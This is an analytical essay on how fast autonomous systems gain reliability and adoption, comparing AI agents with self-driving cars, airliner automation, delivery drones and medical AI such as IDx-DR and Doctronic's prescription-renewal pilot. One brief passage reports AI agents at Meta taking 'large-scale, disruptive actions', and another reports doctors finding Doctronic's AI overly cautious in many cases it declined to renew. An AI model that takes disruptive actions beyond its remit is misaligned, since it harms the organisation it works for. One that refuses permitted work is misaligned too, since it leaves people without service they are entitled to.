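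He does accept part of Karpathy's case, agreeing that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than benchmark scores suggest. He expects this to be true throughout machine learning.

Patel put three further objections to Karpathy in the interview. The first was that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who is waving traffic down another road. Large AI models now come with much of that understanding, he argued, so moving them into a new field might be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo added nine cities in 2026 alone, so if Patel is right, the wait for AI agents in new fields could be very short. Karpathy doubted that the models understand as much as Patel assumed, since they still have many gaps.

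Patel's next point was that a car's computer has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run, while a model in a data center can be far larger and take longer to respond. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected serving millions of office workers to bring its own limits on speed. Patel's last objection was that adding a robotaxi means buying another car, while adding a session with an AI model costs little. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world."

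This concession leaves the march of nines intact, but it removes most of the reason to expect software agents to take as long as cars did to gain each nine of reliability. It applies fully to trading and to much of medical paperwork, but much less to aircraft and weapons.

### What agents did in software

Programming is the best early test, because companies can use agents there without a regulator's approval. Agents are also new. Karpathy said in October 2025 that the two he used daily, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, hadn't existed a year earlier.

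Suppose an agent translates a 500,000-line program into another programming language. If it gets 99.9 percent of the lines right and never checks its work, the new program has 500 faulty lines. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows how the new one should behave. The agent can run both versions, compare the results and correct the differences, which is the kind of checking Christiano had in mind.

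Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than some specialists expected. In January, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast looked much too conservative. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

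That pace gives a rough estimate of how long each nine of reliability would take. On the curve METR fits to software tasks, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Going from 50 to 90 percent on a task of fixed length then takes 3.7 doublings, or 13 to 14 months. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 15 months, and from 99 to 99.9 percent another 14. An agent that now completes a week-long task half the time would reach 99.99 percent in a little under five years. Each nine would come almost five times as fast as METR estimates for Tesla.

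The nearly equal steps follow from the shape of the curve, so they aren't evidence for Karpathy's claim of constant effort. The curve may also be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

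Results look worse when people judge the work by the standards of a job:

- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.
- Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The share that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5 percent when the test came out to 15.8 percent.
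- METR's own staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The disagreement now is whether performance on real work trails the benchmarks by a fixed delay or is falling further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months. That delay will grow unless horizons on real work lengthen equally fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, though four months is a short time from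 which to infer a trend.

Some companies have already moved too early. No regulator blocked Meta's plan to reorganize around agents, which would have cut some teams by 60 percent, but the company abandoned it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), summarizing a report in Ars Technica, mentions agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions" at the company.

Forecasts about AI have missed in both directions, unlike the car companies' promises. Cotra expected too little progress, while the scenario *AI 2027*, which had AI reaching superintelligence within 2027, expected too much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, an estimate later revised to about 75 percent. At those rates, the actual wait is 1.3 to 1.5 times the predicted one, slightly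 better than the ratio of 1.6 for Google's 2012 forecast about cars.

One year is too short to judge Karpathy's ten-year forecast. Agents still fall short of the employee he described, but they have quickly improved at some of what he said they lacked. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The pace of progress in 2026 makes a decade look too long for work that a machine can check, though a decade is still a reasonable guess for work that needs judgment.

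### How Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view

Progress in software also suggests broadening the claim that safety slows learning. Learning slows when it is hard to find out whether an action worked, and danger is just one of the things that can make it hard. Agents improved fastest at coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, so developers can reward a model for millions of correct ones. Models are slow to learn how to choose a good research question, even though the choice endangers nobody, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

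Narayanan and Kapoor have moved toward this distinction themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their trial of AI agents as researchers, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The three still expect AI's effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by its capabilities.

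In 2025 they used self-driving cars as an example of how safety slows development. In 2026 they mentioned the cars as a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers, and they criticized those who would protect existing arrangements for their own sake. The two points are compatible, since a technology can be slow to become safe and then slow to be accepted. But the second delay is partly a choice, and institutions can shorten it.

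In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the argument holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement by automating AI research. Even then, he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The history of self-driving cars can't help us judge how likely such a break is, because better driving never made cars better at designing their own software.

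### Five claims to test

Software has had capable agents for only a couple of years, and it lacks the strict safety rules that apply in many other fields. Aviation, medicine, finance and defense have longer records. If agents follow the same path as self-driving cars, five claims should hold in those fields too.

1. A convincing demonstration comes a decade or more before routine service with no human standing by. The cars took thirteen years. A lag of under five years would count against the claim.
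2. Each nine of reliability costs about the same. With steady effort, the failure rate should fall tenfold in roughly equal stretches of time, without stalling as the system gets better.
3. Safety slows learning. Systems that can practice on records or in a good simulator should improve faster than those that have to learn from live use, where mistakes hurt people.
4. Regulators set the pace. Service should begin soon after the law permits it, and earlier where the law is looser. Neither was generally true of driverless taxis in the United States, but both might be in an industry with a single national regulator.
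5. Assistance comes long before replacement. Systems that help a human should be in common use for many years before any work alone, and the human should stay in the job even after the system can do most of it.

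## Aviation: automated for decades, still crewed

In June 1965 a British European Airways jet flying from Paris to London made the first automatic landing with paying passengers aboard. Sixty-one years later, autopilots fly most of a typical airline route, but every airliner still has two pilots.

An automatic landing system flies the aircraft for a few minutes and leaves nearly all the decisions to the pilots. It follows radio beams from equipment beside the runway, and airlines use it mainly in fog, when pilots have trouble seeing the runway. The pilots still choose the airport, lower the flaps and wheels, talk to controllers and abandon the approach if something looks wrong.

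### From five people to two

In the late 1940s a long-distance airliner could have five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios let pilots talk to controllers themselves, so airlines dropped the radio operator first. They dropped the navigator when they adopted inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements. In the 1980s computers took over most of the flight engineer's monitoring of engines, fuel and electrical systems.

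Union agreements as well as technology affected when airlines cut cockpit crews from three to two. Boeing designed the 737 for two pilots in the 1960s, but United Airlines flew it with a crew of three until the early 1980s because of an agreement with its pilots' union. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and two became standard.

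Going from two pilots to one is a bigger change, because nobody is left to check the pilot's work or take over. Manufacturers therefore proposed a partial step called extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In 2023, Airbus and Dassault were pressing for this, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was considering a limited version that could start as early as 2027, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Airlines could then send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four.

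The proposal would need a change in the law. EASA requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in turbojets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Only small turboprops may fly with one pilot at night or on instruments.

### What the European study tested

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results of a study that EASA commissioned from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine sleepiness, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to examine how a lone pilot coped with normal flight and with failures.

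In the experiments, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes. For the first 15 minutes after waking, that pilot could not act or join in decisions. Under existing European guidance, a pilot can nap in the seat for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

The recovery period matters because of sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Earlier research suggests it can last 35 minutes, more than twice the time the experiment allowed. Most pilots also found the rule hard to follow, and thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit through an emergency without taking part. The simulator tests found no drop in performance after an interrupted rest, even with an engine fire. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the result is weak evidence of how a crew would handle a fire that breaks out while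 one pilot is asleep.

The study also covers how to detect that a lone pilot has fallen ill. In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are less accurate than a fellow pilot, especially when the pilot being monitored is confused rather than unconscious. Software could look for illogical commands, but a pilot may have no reason to enter commands for long stretches of a cruise.

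A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one A350 scenario, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average.

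Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" with two-pilot flight "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that solo cruising is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could judge whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. EASA stresses that the study used today's cockpits as its reference.

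According to the study, airlines would also save hardly any money if the limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, because long flights would still need the extra pilots. Saving more would require regulators to let two pilots work longer shifts as well as let one of them sleep.

### What regulators and unions did next

EASA has turned to what it calls the "smart cockpit", which has systems to reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. It wants evidence that these systems help in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers removing a pilot. It had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

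Pilots' unions take some of the credit. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, recalled that in 2023 "there was talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026." Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, an article for the union, reports that its campaign has since collected letters of support from 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators. Supporters of reduced crews didn't submit a proposal at the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets global standards. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the campaign, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers, according to its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

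The unions have jobs to protect, but the researchers found the same weaknesses independently. It is unclear how much of the delay is due to lobbying and how much to evidence. EASA postponed its decision five months before the final report appeared, but it was running the project and may already have known its findings.

American regulators have moved away from single-pilot flying for some small jets. Effective September 29, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly several Cessna Citation models certified for two pilots, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026).

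### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

An airliner's design needs prior approval, called certification. Under American and European guidance, the manufacturer is expected to list the ways each system could fail and rank them by severity. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
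| Major | Much more work, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft might have 100 different potentially catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

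(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, while the aircraft as a whole may have a higher rate.

No manufacturer could prove such a figure by flying. Under the 3/n rule, it would need three billion failure-free hours. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would log 876,000 hours a year and take about 3,400 years to reach that total. Even 25,000 airliners, roughly the world's jet fleet, would take 40 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

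Engineers get around this with redundancy. Suppose two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft can fly on either. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 ÷ 10,000,000,000

which is ten times better than the standard. Showing that one computer is that reliable takes 300,000 hours without a failure, and 100 units on test benches can do that in about four months.

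Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes and will fail together. Regulators therefore don't accept a failure probability for software, and instead control how companies write it. Developers write detailed requirements, trace every line of code to one of them, and test the code against them. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

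These rules are hard to apply to software that learns. In a neural network trained to recognize runways, a fairly short program combines the camera image with millions of numbers set during training. Engineers can trace the program to its requirements, but not the values of those numbers. Checking how much of the code has been tested also reveals little, because a single image can run nearly every line without showing which runways the network would miss. Retraining can change all the numbers at once, so a company can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

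One workaround is to pair the network with a simple conventional program that overrides it when it breaks a fixed rule, such as a minimum height above the ground. This is much harder to do for decisions with no simple rule, such as which airport to choose in a storm. EASA is moving toward separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

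Aircraft engineers often rate a failure as less severe if they can expect the crew to deal with it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a fault in software that pushed down the nose of its 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, two crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died. The crashes are usually cited as a reason not to trust automation, but they also show that people can be an unreliable backup. A manufacturer that removes the pilots would have to reassess every failure it had rated on the assumption that someone would respond.

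The same arithmetic shows how reliable a lone pilot's backup must be. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that figure is per flight hour, as is usual in aviation medicine, the systems that detect the incapacitation, keep the aircraft safe and wake the other pilot could fail no more than once in every thousand incapacitations. With two healthy pilots at the controls, the chance that unrelated illnesses incapacitate both in the same hour is about one in a trillion.

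### An emergency system that has to beat an unconscious pilot

Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, introduced an emergency system called Autoland in 2019, and the FAA certified it on a small plane in 2020. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency over the radio, lands, and stops on the runway.

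Autoland was easier to approve than an automatic airline pilot, partly because American guidance has long accepted higher failure rates in small aircraft. It also runs only when the alternative is probably a crash. If pilots collapse once in a million hours and Autoland then fails one time in a hundred, the result is one crash per 100 million hours. The same failure rate would be disastrous for ordinary landings. The harder task is making sure that Autoland never takes control by mistake.

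Garmin Autoland's first confirmed use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, near Denver. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and the system landed it without injuries. The automated messages reported an incapacitated pilot, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* explains that the crew were conscious and chose to leave the system on as a precaution. The plane dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only ten months before the landing, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, so old aircraft can gain this kind of autonomy without a new design. But the pilots could have taken over at any time, so the landing doesn't count as operation with no human standing by.

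### Delivery drones

In 2016 the American company Zipline began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, using drones that followed set routes far beyond their operators' sight. US rules introduced that year required a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in view unless the FAA granted a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that most commercial drones still need individual waivers to fly out of sight. The FAA began approving delivery flights without observers in 2023.

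A general rule, Part 108, is close to final. Congress told the FAA to propose one by September 2024, and the agency did so eleven months late. The final version was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before its deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The main dispute is over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. Pilots of small planes avoid collisions largely by looking out of the window, and small drones are hard to see. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comments on that provision in January, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

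Drones are the best evidence in aviation that the law can determine how fast automation spreads. An American company was routinely delivering blood by drone in Rwanda seven years before the US regulator began approving similar flights without observers. Rwanda also had less air traffic and an urgent need for blood, so the law doesn't explain the whole gap.

### EHang's pilotless aircraft

EHang, a Guangzhou company, builds a two-seat electric aircraft called the EH216-S that takes off vertically and has no pilot controls. It follows a planned route while staff on the ground supervise it. China's aviation authority has certified the design, the production and the individual aircraft, and in 2025 it gave an operating certificate to Hey Airlines, a joint venture between EHang and the city of Hefei. By September 2026 EHang had made more than 5,000 passenger flights there, according to *Anhui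 looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026).

EHang still couldn't sell tickets to the general public. A light aircraft with a pilot aboard had a serious accident in late June, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily. The accident didn't involve EHang, but regulators became more cautious and the Hefei approval was delayed. In August the company withdrew its 600 million yuan revenue forecast for the year. Its chief executive, Hu Huazhi, insisted that neither demand nor the technology was at fault.

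EHang is clearly waiting for the permit, but regulators have some reason to be cautious. EHang reports nearly 10,000 safe flights with this series of aircraft. By the 3/n rule, that shows only that serious accidents probably happen less than once in 3,300 flights, while airlines have a fatal accident roughly once in several million. The Hefei flights are also short trips over a park, so they are weak evidence of how the aircraft would perform on longer routes across a city.

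### Cargo planes without crews

Uncrewed cargo planes are further behind, even though they carry no passengers. In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine plane widely used for freight, with nobody aboard. In August 2026 Elroy Air demonstrated a remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo aircraft in Louisiana under a federal trial program, according to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026). Both flights were demonstrations, and a remotely piloted flight isn't autonomous if a person on the ground is flying the aircraft.

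### Dating the milestones

| Milestone | Airliners | Small passenger aircraft | Delivery drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing demonstration | 2020, Airbus A350 tests | 2018, EHang flies passengers | 2014, Google delivers supplies to Australian farms |
| No human standing by | Not reached | 2025, operating certificate in China | 2016, Rwanda |
| Routine service | Not reached | Not reached | 2016, Rwanda |
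| Large share | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The airliner date is the most debatable. In Airbus's 2020 tests, an A350 taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands just over the controls, according to FLYER, a British aviation magazine. But an American military transport had already taken off, crossed the Atlantic and landed under automatic control in 1947. Airliners have gone 79 years without reaching the second milestone if we count from that flight, or six if we count from the A350 tests, which is less than the ten years cars took. Neither the 1947 flight nor the A350 tests showed that a machine could handle storms, failures and traffic without help, so even 2020 may be too early a date for the first milestone.

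Drones went from demonstration to routine service in two years and cars in thirteen, so the drones count against the claim that routine service comes a decade after a demonstration. A failed drone usually destroys only itself and a parcel, while an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. But the risk to passengers can't fully explain why pilotless airliners are taking longer, since pilotless cargo planes are also late and EHang's pilotless aircraft have already carried thousands of people.

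A better explanation is how soon the aircraft can stop or land when something goes wrong. A robotaxi can stop in the road, a delivery drone can come down by parachute, and an EH216-S over a park can land within seconds or minutes. An airliner over the ocean may be three hours from a runway, and its software would have to manage a fire or a failed engine the whole way. Large cargo planes have the same problem to a lesser degree. They need a runway, can kill people on the ground, and share the sky with aircraft whose pilots expect to talk to a person.

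Labor agreements add to the delay for airliners. A union kept an extra person in the 737's cockpit for more than a decade after Boeing considered the job unnecessary. Drones and EHang's sightseeing flights took no jobs from airline pilots, so they met little organized resistance.

Airlines also have less to gain from removing crew than taxi companies do from removing drivers. Removing a taxi's driver saves one wage for every one or two passengers, but removing one pilot from a 300-seat jet saves one wage for every 300 passengers.

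## Medicine: early approval, slow uptake

On April 11, 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the images. This was two and a half years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public. American clinics were now allowed to let a machine work alone, but for years afterwards they hardly did so.

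### What IDx-DR had to prove

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. Specialists recommend regular eye exams, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the schedule. With IDx-DR, a staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's retinas. The software checks that the images are usable, then reports either that the patient needs to see an eye specialist or that the clinic should test again in a year (Lee 2018).

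*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test that persuaded the FDA to approve IDx-DR. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the trial's design left the company little room to bias the results in its favor. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Existing staff photographed their eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent center in Wisconsin graded them. The company froze the software before the trial and discussed the pass marks with the FDA.

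The trial produced complete results for 819 people:

| Result from IDx-DR | Had more than mild disease | Had mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in a year | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. After statistical adjustment, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. The pass marks were 85 and 82.5 percent, respectively.

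IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, so its sensitivity is below 90 percent, or one nine of reliability. The FDA could accept that because most of the misses were not urgent. The software caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease and 37 of the 38 whose sight was in danger. Like Garmin's emergency landing system, IDx-DR had to beat a poor alternative. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists had caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases, and many patients would otherwise have had no exam at all.

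False alarms make up a larger share of referrals when fewer patients have the disease. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have it. IDx-DR would correctly refer about 87 of them, along with about 84 patients who don't need a referral, so nearly half the referrals would be unnecessary. Each of those means an extra visit to a specialist, who will find the error before treating anyone.

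An almost identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues blame the drop partly on less skilled photography and partly on a stricter comparison. Later, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with an ophthalmologist's exam and found that its accuracy fell when unreadable or missing images were counted as results.

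### Approved, insured and little used

An American clinic usually needs a billing code to get paid for a test. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* traces how IDx-DR got one. In 2020 the American Diabetes Association's standards of care first supported this kind of screening, and the body that rates health plans let the AI exam count toward their quality scores. The code, CPT 92229, followed in 2021, three years after the FDA's decision.

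The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, also accepts liability by contract for the software's diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". By 2021 the product, since renamed LumineticsCore, had approval, a payment arrangement and a maker that accepted liability for its errors.

Few patients got the test even then. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 percent of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The true share may be far lower. More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, but *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only 15,097 claims for the new billing code among 11 billion. The database doesn't include every American claim.

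The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. If each tested two patients every working day, they would screen about 500,000 people a year, or less than 2 percent of those with diabetes.

The trial suggests some reasons why clinics hesitate. Only 65 percent of patients completed the photographs on the first attempt, and about a fifth needed three retries. Nearly a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils. A clinic has to buy a camera, train staff and find the time, while most of the benefit goes to patients who keep their sight years later. A company selling medical software has to persuade thousands of separate clinics to change their routines, whereas Waymo decides how many cars to run and collects the fares itself.

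### X-rays without a radiologist

In 2022, Europe approved a second kind of medical AI that works alone. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for chest X-rays with nothing wrong in them and writes the reports itself. It passes every other image to a radiologist. Oxipit could set it to be extremely cautious because a radiologist would have had to read the doubtful images anyway.

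In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal images, while the hospitals' original reports had identified 72 percent. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. If ChestLink had reported those 120 without a radiologist, the hospitals' radiologists would have had 7.8 percent fewer X-rays to read. The reduction would be larger at a clinic with healthier patients, since most of the images in the Danish study were abnormal.

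In this design the system acts alone on the easy cases, much as Waymo started on easy streets. It reaches the "no human standing by" stage early, but may take much longer to handle a large share of the work.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would read images better within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015, and unfilled jobs were at a record high.

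In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice about training was wrong even if he meant only image analysis. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI had taken over all of that interpretation, hospitals would still have needed about 64 percent of their radiologists' hours for the same amount of work. Demand also grew, and cheaper or faster reading can encourage doctors to order more scans.

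General-purpose models have improved quickly at the part of the job Hinton had in mind. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly and trainees 45 percent. GPT-5 scored 30 percent, and about two months later Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent. Such models also reduce the work needed to attempt new tasks. Abràmoff and colleagues had spent almost two decades refining an algorithm for a single disease. Doctronic, an American company, was renewing prescriptions for dozens of conditions a little over two years after it opened its AI health assistant to the public in September 2023.

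The newer models therefore shorten the time it takes to build a system. They have much less effect on billing codes, liability or the rest of a radiologist's job, so they give more reason to expect many new approvals than a rapid fall in the number of doctors.

### A warning system that missed most of the patients

Good test results don't guarantee that a system will work in a hospital. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. In Epic's own tests, the model scored 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

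Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of those, or 67 percent. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, and 88 percent of these were false alarms. It caught only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

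*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study at Michigan, suggests that the original score was so high largely because the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried. The model scored 0.87 on predictions made throughout a patient's stay, but 0.53 on those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected infection.

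Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it. Epic didn't need FDA clearance to sell it at the time. Hospitals that already had Epic's software could switch on the alerts without buying equipment. A doctor also remained responsible for every decision. IDx-DR spread much less, despite having much better evidence. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than evidence, at least for a tool that only gave advice.

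### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

US state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has an office that can suspend some state rules for a company with a promising AI product, and in January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved program of its kind. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the first renewals had gone out in December 2025. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

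*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. For 12 months, the state won't punish either Doctronic for letting software authorize prescription renewals or the doctors whose names appear on them. It also waives the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient. Patients can still sue, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

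A patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. The patient then answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests. The AI either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

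Human checks loosen in stages. Doctors start out like safety drivers, reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5 to 10 percent each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two stages as applying separately to each group of medicines. That would explain why doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the program, when Fierce Healthcare interviewed Doctronic's founders for *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

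In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. A second doctor looked at the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommendations. Doctronic advertises 97 percent agreement with doctors, which matches the more lenient count. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it didn't renew, a mistake that wastes patients' time but is unlikely to hurt them.

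The program is also small. Between January and September 2026 it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2 percent of its completed renewals.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. By the 3/n rule, 600 renewals without harm would still be compatible with a harm rate as high as one in 200, and this assumes that someone would notice and report any harm. A patient on the wrong dose of thyroid medicine may feel unwell for months without connecting it to a renewal.

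### The doctors' objections

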